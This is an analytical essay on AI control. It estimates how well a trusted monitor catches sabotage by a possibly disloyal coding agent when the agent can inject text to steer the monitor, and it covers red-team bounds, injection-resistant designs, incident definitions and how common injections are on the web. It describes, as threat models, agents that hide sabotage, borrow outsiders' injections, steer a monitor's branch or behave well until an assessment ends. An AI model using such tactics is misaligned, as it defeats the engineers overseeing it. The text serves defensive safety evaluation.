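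Random review works better against repeated sabotage. With r = 0.02, the company has a 51% chance of catching at least one of 35 sabotaged edits, even if an injection works on all of them. In the earlier case, where one text works on either all edits or none, the chance that the agent is never caught falls from 45% after five edits to about 7% after a hundred. But if an agent needs to succeed only once, for example by planting one backdoor in a payment system, random review still has only a 2% chance of catching it when the injection works.

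### Do the results depend on the monitor?

Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* that control protocols relying on a monitor failed across diverse monitors when the adversary could inject prompts into the monitor. A company could object that these results apply only to the monitors the researchers tested, and that its own is better.

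This has some merit, because models differ greatly in how easily attackers can hijack them. On a later version of the public competition's benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a set of fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Schneier on Security argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If the company's monitor resisted its agent's injections as well as Opus 5 resisted these attacks, q would be below the 5.4% threshold and the estimate would stay at 0.90.

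But that 2.0% comes from 1,130 attacks that had worked on other models, none of them designed to beat Opus 5. In the coding test, where the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If a monitor had these rates, an agent with one attempt would gain nothing by injecting, but an agent that could practise 200 times on a copy would have a q of about 33%, and the estimate would fall to 0.65. The attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better. A trusted monitor will also usually be weaker than Opus 5.

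The objection is therefore about the value of q and doesn't affect the formula. With d = 0.90 and r = 0.02, the estimate falls below 0.90 if injections work more than about 10% of the time, even if the company catches every failed attempt. If the company has measured d but not q, and has no other checks, it can conclude only that the estimate lies between 0.02 and 0.90. Results from other companies' monitors can suggest which part of that range is likely, but to narrow it with any confidence, the company has to measure q on its own monitor, using attackers who have had the chance to practise.

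## When an evaluation may treat the monitor as robust

Measuring q takes skilled attackers and a lot of their time, so a company will want to know when it can skip the measurement or stop. A monitor can be robust enough without withstanding every injection. In the running example, an agent gains nothing by injecting while q is below 5.4%, so a monitor with q below that threshold keeps the safety estimate at 0.90. An evaluator can assume that q is below the threshold, assume that every injection works, or measure q.

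### Three stances on an unknown q

An evaluator who assumes robustness sets q to 0 and reports d, which is 0.90 here. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn how well a monitor recognises sabotage. Researchers comparing how well two monitors understand code don't need injections, and leaving them out makes the test less work to run and easier to repeat. A safety case can also assume robustness if someone else supplies the evidence for it, such as an engineer who shows that the agent's free text never reaches the monitor. But the evaluator has to state the condition next to the number, by saying that the monitor catches 90% of sabotage if the agent can't steer it.

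The opposite assumption is that injections always work, so q = 1. The estimate is then 0.02, or about 0.31 with the automated tests described earlier. It doesn't depend on the red team's skill at writing injections, and no newly discovered injection can lower it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give some grounds for this pessimism in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, where they say they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while agents and their defences rely on current language models. The assumption suits harm that a company can't undo, such as the leak of a customer database. But it gives every monitor the same score. A monitor with a q of 1% and one with a q of 90% both get 0.02, so the estimate gives the company no reason to choose the better one.

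An evaluator who measures injectability uses an upper bound on q in the formula. This gives the company credit for a monitor that resists injections, with less credit for a small test than for a large one. However, a poor red team produces a bound that makes the monitor look more robust than it is.

For most deployments, the measured figure is the best main estimate, with the q = 1 figure reported beside it. The q = 1 figure shows how much protection the company would have left if the red team had missed an injection that always works.

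### What a clean test proves

Suppose the red team makes n independent attempts to turn the monitor's verdict and all of them fail. If the true success rate is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%. If the true success rate were higher, the red team would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

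A monitor can go through a test without being hijacked even if its true hijack rate is above zero. At a true rate of 0.5% per attempt, it has about a 22% chance (0.995^300) of getting through 300 attempts without being hijacked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that evaluators need 299 trials without a failure to keep below 5% the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% failure rate.

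The company in the example needs fewer, because its threshold is 5.4%. The table uses the exact formula, since 3/n is slightly too high for small n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on q | Safety estimate at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| 56 | 5.2% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.90 |

Beyond about 56 clean attempts, more testing doesn't raise the estimate, because the agent would do at least as well by hiding its sabotage without an injection. The table treats d and e as known, but evaluators estimate those from samples too, so they should use cautious values for all three.

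The same method works when some attempts succeed. If 3 out of 100 do, the measured rate of 3% suggests that injecting doesn't benefit the attacker. But the 95% upper bound is about 7.6%, which gives an estimate of 0.88.

#### What counts as an attempt

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, but in many tests they aren't. If the red team tries 30 texts on each of ten sabotaged edits, it makes 300 attempts, but attempts on the same edit tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

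If the agent could practise on a copy of the monitor, each attempt should be a whole campaign in which the red team gets a fresh sabotaged edit, practises as much as its affordances allow, and then submits its best text. Fifty-six clean campaigns would support an estimate of 0.90 against such an agent, but they take far more resources than 56 single tries.

Testing several monitors and keeping the one that passes also weakens the evidence. A monitor with a true rate of 1% passes a 300-attempt test about 5% of the time. If a company tests ten such monitors, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should therefore retest the monitor it picks on new tasks.

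Clean tests are much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean trials favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A company may need q to be below one in 10,000, perhaps because a single success would be catastrophic. Showing that q is this low would take about 30,000 clean campaigns. No company will run that many, so a company with this requirement needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the monitor.

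### The bound covers only the attacks in the test

Evaluators often subtract the attack success rate from one and call the result robustness. For models with a discrete output, such as AI judges, this number estimates robustness to a fixed family of attacks, averaged over a stated mix of attacks and inputs (Maloyan, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*). A larger test makes the estimate more precise but adds no new kinds of attack to the family.

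For example, Maloyan reports that attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the judge Gemma-3-4B alone, but 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. The committee therefore withstood about four in five of the attacks in that test, but this result doesn't predict how it would do against an attacker who had studied the committee.

Even within a fixed family, the average can be far below what a well-informed attacker achieves. Maloyan defines both quantities. In simplified notation, for a judge h, an input x and an attack a:

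average vulnerability = E over x and a of [a succeeds against h on x]

adaptive vulnerability = E over x of [max over a of (a succeeds against h on x)]

The bracket is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average. The adaptive figure can't be lower than the average figure when both use the same attacks. In the earlier example, where two injections each work on a different half of the tasks, the average figure is 50% and the adaptive figure is 100%.

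Maloyan also proves an upper limit on vulnerability, based on how often no small change to the input alters a judge's decision. The proof covers only attacks that stay within a set distance of the original text. Prompt injections generally don't, so for them Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to data. An evaluator therefore can't certify a monitor against injections by showing that small edits don't change its scores.

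#### Old test cases

A fixed set of attacks can also stop working while the model remains vulnerable. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares a selection of existing test cases with newly generated ones. No attack in the existing selection succeeded, even without a defence, which the researchers attribute to their use of a recent model. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 20% of the time with MELON, a defence that adaptive attacks had beaten in earlier work. Every rate the researchers report is a multiple of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 new cases, and the difference between 17.5% and 20% could be a single case. The difference between 0% on the existing cases and 17.5% on the new ones is harder to dismiss as chance.

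An old attack set is still useful for finding weak monitors quickly, because the company knows its monitor is vulnerable if a published injection works. If none works, the company has learned little, because a vulnerable monitor might also have passed.

Kaur assesses how informative a test is by comparing how often it would succeed against a vulnerable model and against a safe one. Suppose a red team's campaigns would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable monitor and 10% against a robust one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the monitor is robust by nine (0.9/0.1). If the two success rates were 90% and 85%, a failed campaign would multiply the odds by only 1.5 (0.15/0.10). A high success rate against vulnerable monitors therefore makes a test informative only if the rate against robust monitors is clearly lower.

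Evaluators can check whether a red team is capable of hijacking a monitor by giving it one that they already know to be vulnerable. If the red team can't hijack that one either, its failure against the company's monitor is almost no evidence that the company's monitor is robust.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

A red team can't try every injection, but engineers can sometimes build the system so that injected text can't influence a decision. q would then be low because of how the system works, whatever the attacker writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six agent designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

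| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Change the answer about its own document |
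| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

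Their case study closest to a monitor is a system that ranks job applicants. A separate model scores each résumé, and a later step ranks the scores. An applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé can still raise their own score but can't directly lower a rival's. This is a real gain in security for an employer, because applicants could also raise their scores by writing a better résumé.

The same guarantee doesn't solve the main problem for a monitor. If a separate copy of the monitor scores each edit, text in one edit can't change the score of another. But the agent can still put text in an edit to lower that edit's own score. It could also raise the scores of its harmless edits to fill the review queue.

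#### CaMeL and the monitor's two branches

Debenedetti and colleagues implemented the code-then-execute design in a system called CaMeL in 2025. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans and issues the tool calls without reading untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads the data but can only return values. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and blocks it from being passed to a tool if a security policy forbids this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a related system called FIDES, contrasts such deterministic guarantees with detectors and prompt changes, which only make attacks less likely to work.

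CaMeL's guarantee covers which steps a system may take. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a remaining weakness called branch steering. The plan contains branches for different situations, and an attacker misleads the model that reads the screen so that the system takes a dangerous one. A monitor's plan permits two branches, sending the action to an engineer or letting it through, so an agent that steers the monitor into the second branch does not violate the plan.

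A follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), still lists checking the meaning of free-form content as an open problem for its own system, and that kind of check is largely what a monitor is for.

Tests of CaMeL against false data support the same conclusion. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes injected data from injected instructions. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, even without a defence. Injected data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies and 0% of the time in its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as a value that determines which branch a program takes. A monitor can't simply adopt the strict mode, because the text it reads has to influence whether an engineer sees the action.

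#### How far the guarantees reach

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the loss comparatively modest on the AgentDojo tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but usefulness was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a rival defence, kept usefulness at 90% with an attack success rate of 7.5%. If there were 40 cases, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor.

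A defence that copies only part of a design may not protect as well as the original. In *INFUSE*, a defence that applied CaMeL's central idea to agents that type commands left the attack success rate about the same, though this finding doesn't apply to CaMeL itself. There is little evidence yet on how well such designs resist adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that attacks on one defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after. The result is preliminary (n = 3), and the study didn't test CaMeL.

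A guarantee also depends on the rules and software that enforce it. *SPA* (2026) notes that with richer policies, security depends on whether people wrote each tool's policy correctly and completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's restricted form of Python has features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, designers often relax a system's guarantee to keep it usable, and reviewers should examine that relaxation closely.

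For any design, an evaluator can therefore ask what the agent's text can still change. If the text can't change the monitor's instructions or the scores of other actions, the red team can leave out attacks that depend on those changes, once it has tried and failed to get around the barrier that prevents them. If the text can still change the score of its own action, the evaluator has to measure q.

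### Seeing more or being harder to steer

A company can lower q by showing the monitor less of what the agent writes. It could remove code comments and the agent's explanations, or have ordinary software fill in a form that lists which files changed and which functions the new code calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for coding agents, in which a quarantined model turns outside documentation into a strictly formatted description, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters, so an injection is unlikely to survive.

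The monitor then loses information that it could have used to recognise sabotage. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* notes the same problem for agents, where blocking the influence of outside data can remove information that a task needs. Illustrative numbers for a monitor that sees everything and one that sees only a restricted form, both with r = 0.02, show how the trade-off can work out:

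| Monitor | d | e | q | Caught if the agent injects | Safety estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sees less | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The restricted monitor is worse at recognising sabotage but gives the higher estimate. An agent facing it does best without an injection, and the company catches it 75% of the time. The monitor that sees everything is better only if its q is low enough:

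0.95 − 0.93q > 0.75, so q < 0.20/0.93 ≈ 0.215

An evaluator who assumed both monitors were robust would compare 0.90 with 0.75 and choose the wrong monitor. The restricted monitor's estimate stays at 0.75 until its own q exceeds about 6.4%, which leaves some room for error.

If the engineers have time for a second queue, the company could run both monitors and review whatever either one ranks highly. Suppose the restricted monitor still catches 75% of the sabotage when an injection defeats the monitor that sees everything. The estimate would then be 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75, or about 0.89. The gain would be smaller if the same edits tended to get past both monitors.

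There is some evidence that monitors catch less misuse when they see less of the conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work, allowing false alarms on at most 10% of harmless records. When users spread a harmful goal over a long conversation, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the harmful records. A monitor that judged the agent's current action using the whole conversation up to that point flagged 94%.

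Splitting the monitor into two roles gave mixed results. In a version modelled on CaMeL, one role read the untrusted content and the other gave the verdict. About a quarter of harmless records received the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. Pramod and colleagues traced most of these scores to the reader's summary, which biased the other role towards a harmful verdict. In another version, one role quoted relevant passages and the other scored them. This version flagged 93% of the harmful records, but the scorer still read words from the untrusted content, so it may be no harder to hijack.

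Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark isn't evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary, so their results can inform estimates of d but not q. They also cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when they saw less. Restricting the input may therefore not hurt the monitor's performance in some cases, and a company should measure d with and without the restriction before assuming that it faces a trade-off.

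### When the evidence expires

A measured q applies to one monitor, one set of instructions, and attackers with stated abilities. If any of these changes, the old bound may no longer hold.

A new monitor, including a new version of the same model, needs a new test of d, e and q. A company that rents its monitor from a provider should therefore stay on one version or find out when the provider changes it. New instructions need the same tests, since different instructions changed AI judges' failure rates by tens of percentage points. An engineer who rewrites one line of the instructions to reduce false alarms could make the monitor easier to hijack without noticing.

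A more capable agent can raise q even if the monitor stays the same, because it may write better injections than the original red team did. The company should repeat the search for attacks with a red team assisted by a model at least as capable as the new agent. It should also repeat the search if the agent gains access that the red team lacked, such as permission to read the monitor's settings.

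Newly published attacks are the easiest change to check, because the company can run them against the monitor within hours. If one works, the old estimate is wrong. If none works, the red team should still try to adapt them before the company renews the estimate.

An evaluation report should therefore list the versions it covers and the date of the last search for attacks. After a relevant change, the company can use the q = 1 figure until it has repeated the test. If that figure is 0.02, the company will probably need to restrict the agent's access in the meantime.

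#### A quiet period is weak evidence

A company might hope to renew its estimate by pointing to months of operation without a known incident. But an agent with a working injection may be waiting for a better opportunity. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an adversary that behaves exactly like an unattacked system until it passes an assessment and attacks only afterwards. If nobody checks the system after it passes, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least:

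H(v − p)(1 − γ)

H is the number of unchecked tasks after the assessment, v is the rate of harmful events during an attack, p is the normal rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. With H = 100, v = 0.50, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the result is about 47 extra harmful events. A stricter statistical test doesn't reduce this number if unattacked systems still pass 95% of the time. Months of quiet operation don't avoid the problem, but red-team tests do during the assessment, because the red team attacks while the evaluators are watching.

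Continued checking helps if the company can withdraw its approval. In Singh's experiments, live monitoring with permanent withdrawal cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary could see the rule and the running statistic. The system also completed fewer tasks. Singh assumes trustworthy records of what happened, which a company can't get from a monitor that the agent may have hijacked. The company could use the engineers' random checks instead. But if the engineers check 20 out of 1,000 actions a day, an agent that sabotages one edit a week and always gets past the monitor would go undetected for a year about 35% of the time (0.98^52).

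## Injections from outside attackers and how to budget for them

Some of the text the monitor reads comes from outsiders, because the agent quotes web pages, bug reports and library documentation in its work. Anyone who can write in these sources is a potential outside attacker. The company can plan for their injections by setting an injection budget, which is the number or probability of successful outside injections it will tolerate over a stated period.

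A budget doesn't work for every outside injection, because a disloyal agent may be the one deciding which of them the monitor sees.

### Hijacked agents, hijacked monitors and borrowed injections

Text from outsiders can cause three kinds of incident. In an agent hijacking, text on a web page causes the agent to act for the page's author, for example by sending a customer list to a stranger. In a monitor hijacking, an honest agent quotes a page and the quoted text changes the monitor's verdict. In a borrowed injection, a disloyal agent finds an outsider's text that lowers suspicion scores and quotes it next to its own sabotage.

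The company needs to estimate how often agent and monitor hijackings happen. An honest agent opens pages because its task calls for them, and the author of a hostile page usually doesn't know when the agent will visit. The number of successful injections then depends on how many pages the agent reads, what share of them carry an injection, and how often an injection works. A worst-case estimate would be of little use because the agent may never open the page that could hijack it, even though such a page probably exists somewhere on the web.

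When an agent uses a borrowed injection, it chooses which page to take it from, so it can search for a suitable text even if only one page in 100,000 carries one. Evaluators therefore have to assume that the agent uses the best text it could find, and include that attack in the safety estimate.

Hijacking the monitor often does no harm. If the agent's action is harmless, no engineer needed to read it, so a lower suspicion score makes no difference. The hijacking causes harm only if the action is harmful, which can be because the agent made an honest mistake, the quoted library contains a flaw that its author wants in the product, or the same page also hijacked the agent. A budget that counts every verdict changed by an injection therefore overstates the harm, but changed verdicts are much easier to estimate than missed harm.

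### How three US agencies classify injections

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which draws a related distinction. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells US government agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, as the new term for AI.

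The document defines an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys an injection is following an adversarial source, so its action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. According to National Law Review, a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The same event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

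The distinction is useful because the two problems need different fixes. If a web page made the agent leak the customer list, the company can block the page and restrict where the agent sends data. If the agent leaked the list on its own, blocking pages won't help, and the company has a reason to stop using that model. Counting the two separately also makes it easier to compare models. If the agencies counted hijackings as control incidents, a model that reads a lot of web pages could look more disloyal than one that reads none.

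Applied literally, the definition sorts the cases like this:

| Case | Who directed the agent's harmful action | Control incident? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page hijacks the agent | An outsider | No | A rate |
| An honest agent quotes a page that hijacks the monitor | Nobody, because the agent did its task | No | A rate |
| A disloyal agent quotes a stranger's injection beside its sabotage | Nobody | Yes | A worst case |
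| A disloyal agent writes its own injection | Nobody | Yes | A worst case |

When an outsider's text hijacks the monitor, oversight has failed even though the agent did nothing wrong. The company could still record this as a near-miss, which National Law Review describes as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The voluntary practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to treat the outputs they monitor as potentially containing exploits aimed at the monitors. Operators should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An operator that follows this advice will prepare for a hijacked monitor regardless of how it classifies the event.

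#### Two cases with the same records

The cases in the middle two rows of the table can leave identical records. In both, an edit quotes a web page, the page contains an injection, and the monitor gives the edit a low score. If the edit also contains a flaw, the company has to decide whether the agent made a mistake and happened to quote the page, or quoted it to hide sabotage. That depends on the agent's aims, which the company cannot reliably determine.

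A disloyal agent could benefit from this uncertainty, since the page gives it an innocent explanation. The company can look for evidence against that explanation, such as the page having nothing to do with the task. It can also remove the injection from the page and rerun the task. If the agent keeps adding the flaw, the injection didn't cause it. One rerun isn't enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a NIST workshop held in May 2026, notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Until the company has better evidence, it is safer to treat such a case as sabotage.

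#### Does the definition leave a gap?

The opinion article in TechRadar calls the definition a blind spot because it excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a model with a backdoor. By its author's own count, there were more than 80 incidents of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluations, and about half of them reached an outside party. AI companies had disclosed about 30. A company whose systems an agent breaks into needs the same help whether the agent acted on its own or on a stranger's instructions.

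However, the agencies haven't ignored injections. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering an update to its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them. Excluding injections is therefore reasonable in a document about agents that misbehave on their own, provided the other guidance follows.

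Even then, a smaller gap could remain. Both kinds of report may omit cases where an outsider's text makes a monitor pass a harmless action, because the agent has done nothing wrong and nobody has suffered a loss. A company that wants to know how often this happens will have to collect the figures itself.

To do so, it needs records of what the agent and the monitor read. The TechRadar article recommends logs created by the system the agent acts on, because the agent can't write them. Such logs can show that the agent changed a file, but not that it was following instructions from a web page. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop also noted that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injections. The records also have to last long enough. TechRadar puts typical retention at 90 days and notes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a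 breach.

### How common injections are on the web

Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They first looked for well-known injection phrases, then had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious text, and checked the results by hand. The first step alone would have been misleading, because most matches came from harmless material such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

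Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, or attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business. Google found only a few that tried to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. Others tried to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant, but Google thought the simple example it showed was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year (1.32^4 ≈ 3.0), though three months is too short to establish a trend.

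Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so a company can't use it to work out how many injections to expect. The search also missed injections with unusual wording, and it didn't cover most social media, which Common Crawl doesn't archive.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as real injections by grouping similar cases and inspecting them by hand. The injections were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (a host is roughly a website).

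Khodayari and colleagues' headline figure is higher, at 15,387 injections, but 3,312 of those came from targeted searches of two other databases, Censys and Shodan. Dividing 15,387 by 1.2 billion would therefore overstate how common injections are. Their own prevalence estimate uses only Common Crawl, where about 81 pages in every 10 million carry at least one injection.

Pages are a better unit for a budget than injections, because several injections on one page aren't independent attempts. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one page with 24 injections.

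The figure of 81 could be too low, because a phrase search misses injections that use other wording. It could also be too high, because many of the injections it found aren't attacks in the ordinary sense. In the full set of 15,387, Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 as attempts to identify bots, with some overlap between categories. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secrets or a system's instructions.

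None of the five kinds of target in the study monitors another AI system. Software that screens job applicants comes closest, but only 48 of the study's injections promoted a job candidate.

### Turning prevalence into a budget

The budget starts with a multiplication:

expected successes = N × f × q

N is the number of pages the monitor reads in the period, f is the share of those pages that carry an injection, and q is the chance that such a page changes the monitor's verdict. Here q covers only text written by outsiders, not text written by the agent.

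Take a large company whose monitor reads 10 million pages a month in the records of its agents' work. With f = 9,676 / 1.2 billion, it will come across about 81 pages with injections. If q is 1%, the company should expect 0.81 successes a month. If the pages succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)^81 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.81) ≈ 55%

| q | Expected successes a month | Chance of at least one |
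|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 4.2% | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.81 | 55% |
| 0.6% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The values from 0.6% to 8% come from a test in which Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. They used 100 different injections and showed each model every page in four formats. Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs, and in 8.0% when they saw the page as plain text. Commercial models with undisclosed parameters followed it in 0.6% of runs. These rates are only rough starting points, because the test measured whether a model abandoned its summary, not whether a monitor changed its verdict. They still matter to a company that wants to use a small trusted model as its monitor, because at such rates an injection would almost certainly succeed every month.

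A budget needs a stated period. A company that accepts a 1% chance each month accepts an 11% chance over a year. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, it would need to get q down to about 1 in 96,000. It can't show this by ordinary testing, since by the 3/n rule, showing even 1 in 8,000 takes 24,000 attempts with no successes.

#### Repeated texts

Outsiders reuse a small number of texts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. A company can test its monitor against all 363 in a range of contexts. This doesn't protect against new texts, but it lets the company measure how its monitor handles the common ones instead of guessing.

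The repetition also affects the chance of at least one success in a given month. If all 81 pages carried the same text, and that text had a 1% chance of working on every page and a 99% chance of working on none, the company would still expect 0.81 successes a month. But the chance of at least one would be 1% instead of 55%, and any month with a success would have 81 of them. A company that can cope with an occasional success but not with dozens at once should therefore limit the number of successes possible in a month as well as the probability of having any.

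#### Lowering the number of injections the monitor reads

A company that misses its target can lower N or f instead of looking for a more robust monitor. It could start by removing the technical headers that a web server sends with a page. In the Common Crawl data, these headers contained at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections (45%), and a monitor rarely needs them to judge an action.

It could go further and pass on only the text visible to a person on the page. Khodayari and colleagues checked the visibility of the injections they could still find, and about 98% were invisible to human readers. If that share held for the 81 pages, only about 1.4 pages with injections would remain, and at q = 1% the monthly chance of a successful injection would fall from 55% to about 1.4%.

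Unit 42's data is less encouraging because 37.8% of the injections in it were in plain view. At that rate, about 31 of the 81 pages would remain after filtering, and the chance would still be 26%. The two studies collected and classified their cases differently, so a company should test the filter on the kinds of pages its agents read. Attackers who learn of the filter can also switch to visible text.

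Simply converting a page to plain text may make injections more likely to work. Across all 13 models, they worked 3.9% of the time on plain text and 1.1% of the time on pages that kept their formatting code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the pages with code were too long for some models, which produced no summary in 20.3% of those runs.

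Blocking known hosts is easy, since the whole Common Crawl sample had only 285, though the list would need updates. Of the affected pages with an archived copy, two-thirds had already carried an injection a year earlier, which suggests that many injections last. But when the researchers revisited pages with injections in the page's visible structure about three months after the snapshot, roughly a third of those injections were gone.

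### Why a web average can mislead

The software company in the running example is much smaller. If each of its 1,000 daily actions involves one web page, the monitor reads about 30,000 pages a month. At the average rate, it will read an expected 0.24 pages with injections a month. With q = 1%, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 3%, so the company might reasonably decide to spend its money elsewhere.

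That conclusion assumes that nobody targets the company. Suppose one attacker wants a flaw in its product and files 20 bug reports a month, each with an injection for the agent to quote. With the same q of 1%, the monthly chance of success is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, compared with 0.24% from the web average. The attacker can also revise the text after each failure, so q may rise over time. Prevalence on the web is almost no help in estimating this risk, which depends on how much someone would gain from a flaw in the product and how easily strangers can get text in front of the agent.

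Outside attackers have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers with prompt injections. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page for "military glasses" that contained hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. An advertisement reviewer resembles a monitor because it reads material from someone who wants a favourable verdict. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world case of its kind, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

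Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Forcepoint's researchers also note that attackers gain more from hijacking an AI system that can make payments or run commands than one that only summarises pages. A company should expect more targeted injections as it gives its agents more authority, even if the average across the web stays the same.

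The rate also varies widely between sites. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and higher rates beyond the top 100,000. Job listing, shopping and web hosting sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites. An agent that mostly reads the documentation of well-known libraries may therefore encounter fewer injections than average, while one that reads strangers' bug reports may encounter far more.

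The company can replace the web average with its own count by having software search everything the agent quotes for known injections, with a separate count for sources that strangers can write to. For sources where someone might target the company, an adaptive red team with an outsider's knowledge and access will give a better estimate of q than a sample of web pages.

### When the agent chooses what to read

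The budget's formula assumes that pages carry injections at random. If a disloyal agent decides which page carries one, f can be 1 for the page that matters, however rare pages with injections are on the web.

The average q no longer applies either. Suppose the 363 templates were equally common, and four of them always flipped the monitor's verdict while the rest never did. The q in the budget would be about 1% (4/363), because an honest agent would only quote one of those four by chance, but the q in the safety estimate would be 100%, because a disloyal agent that knew which four worked would always use one of them.

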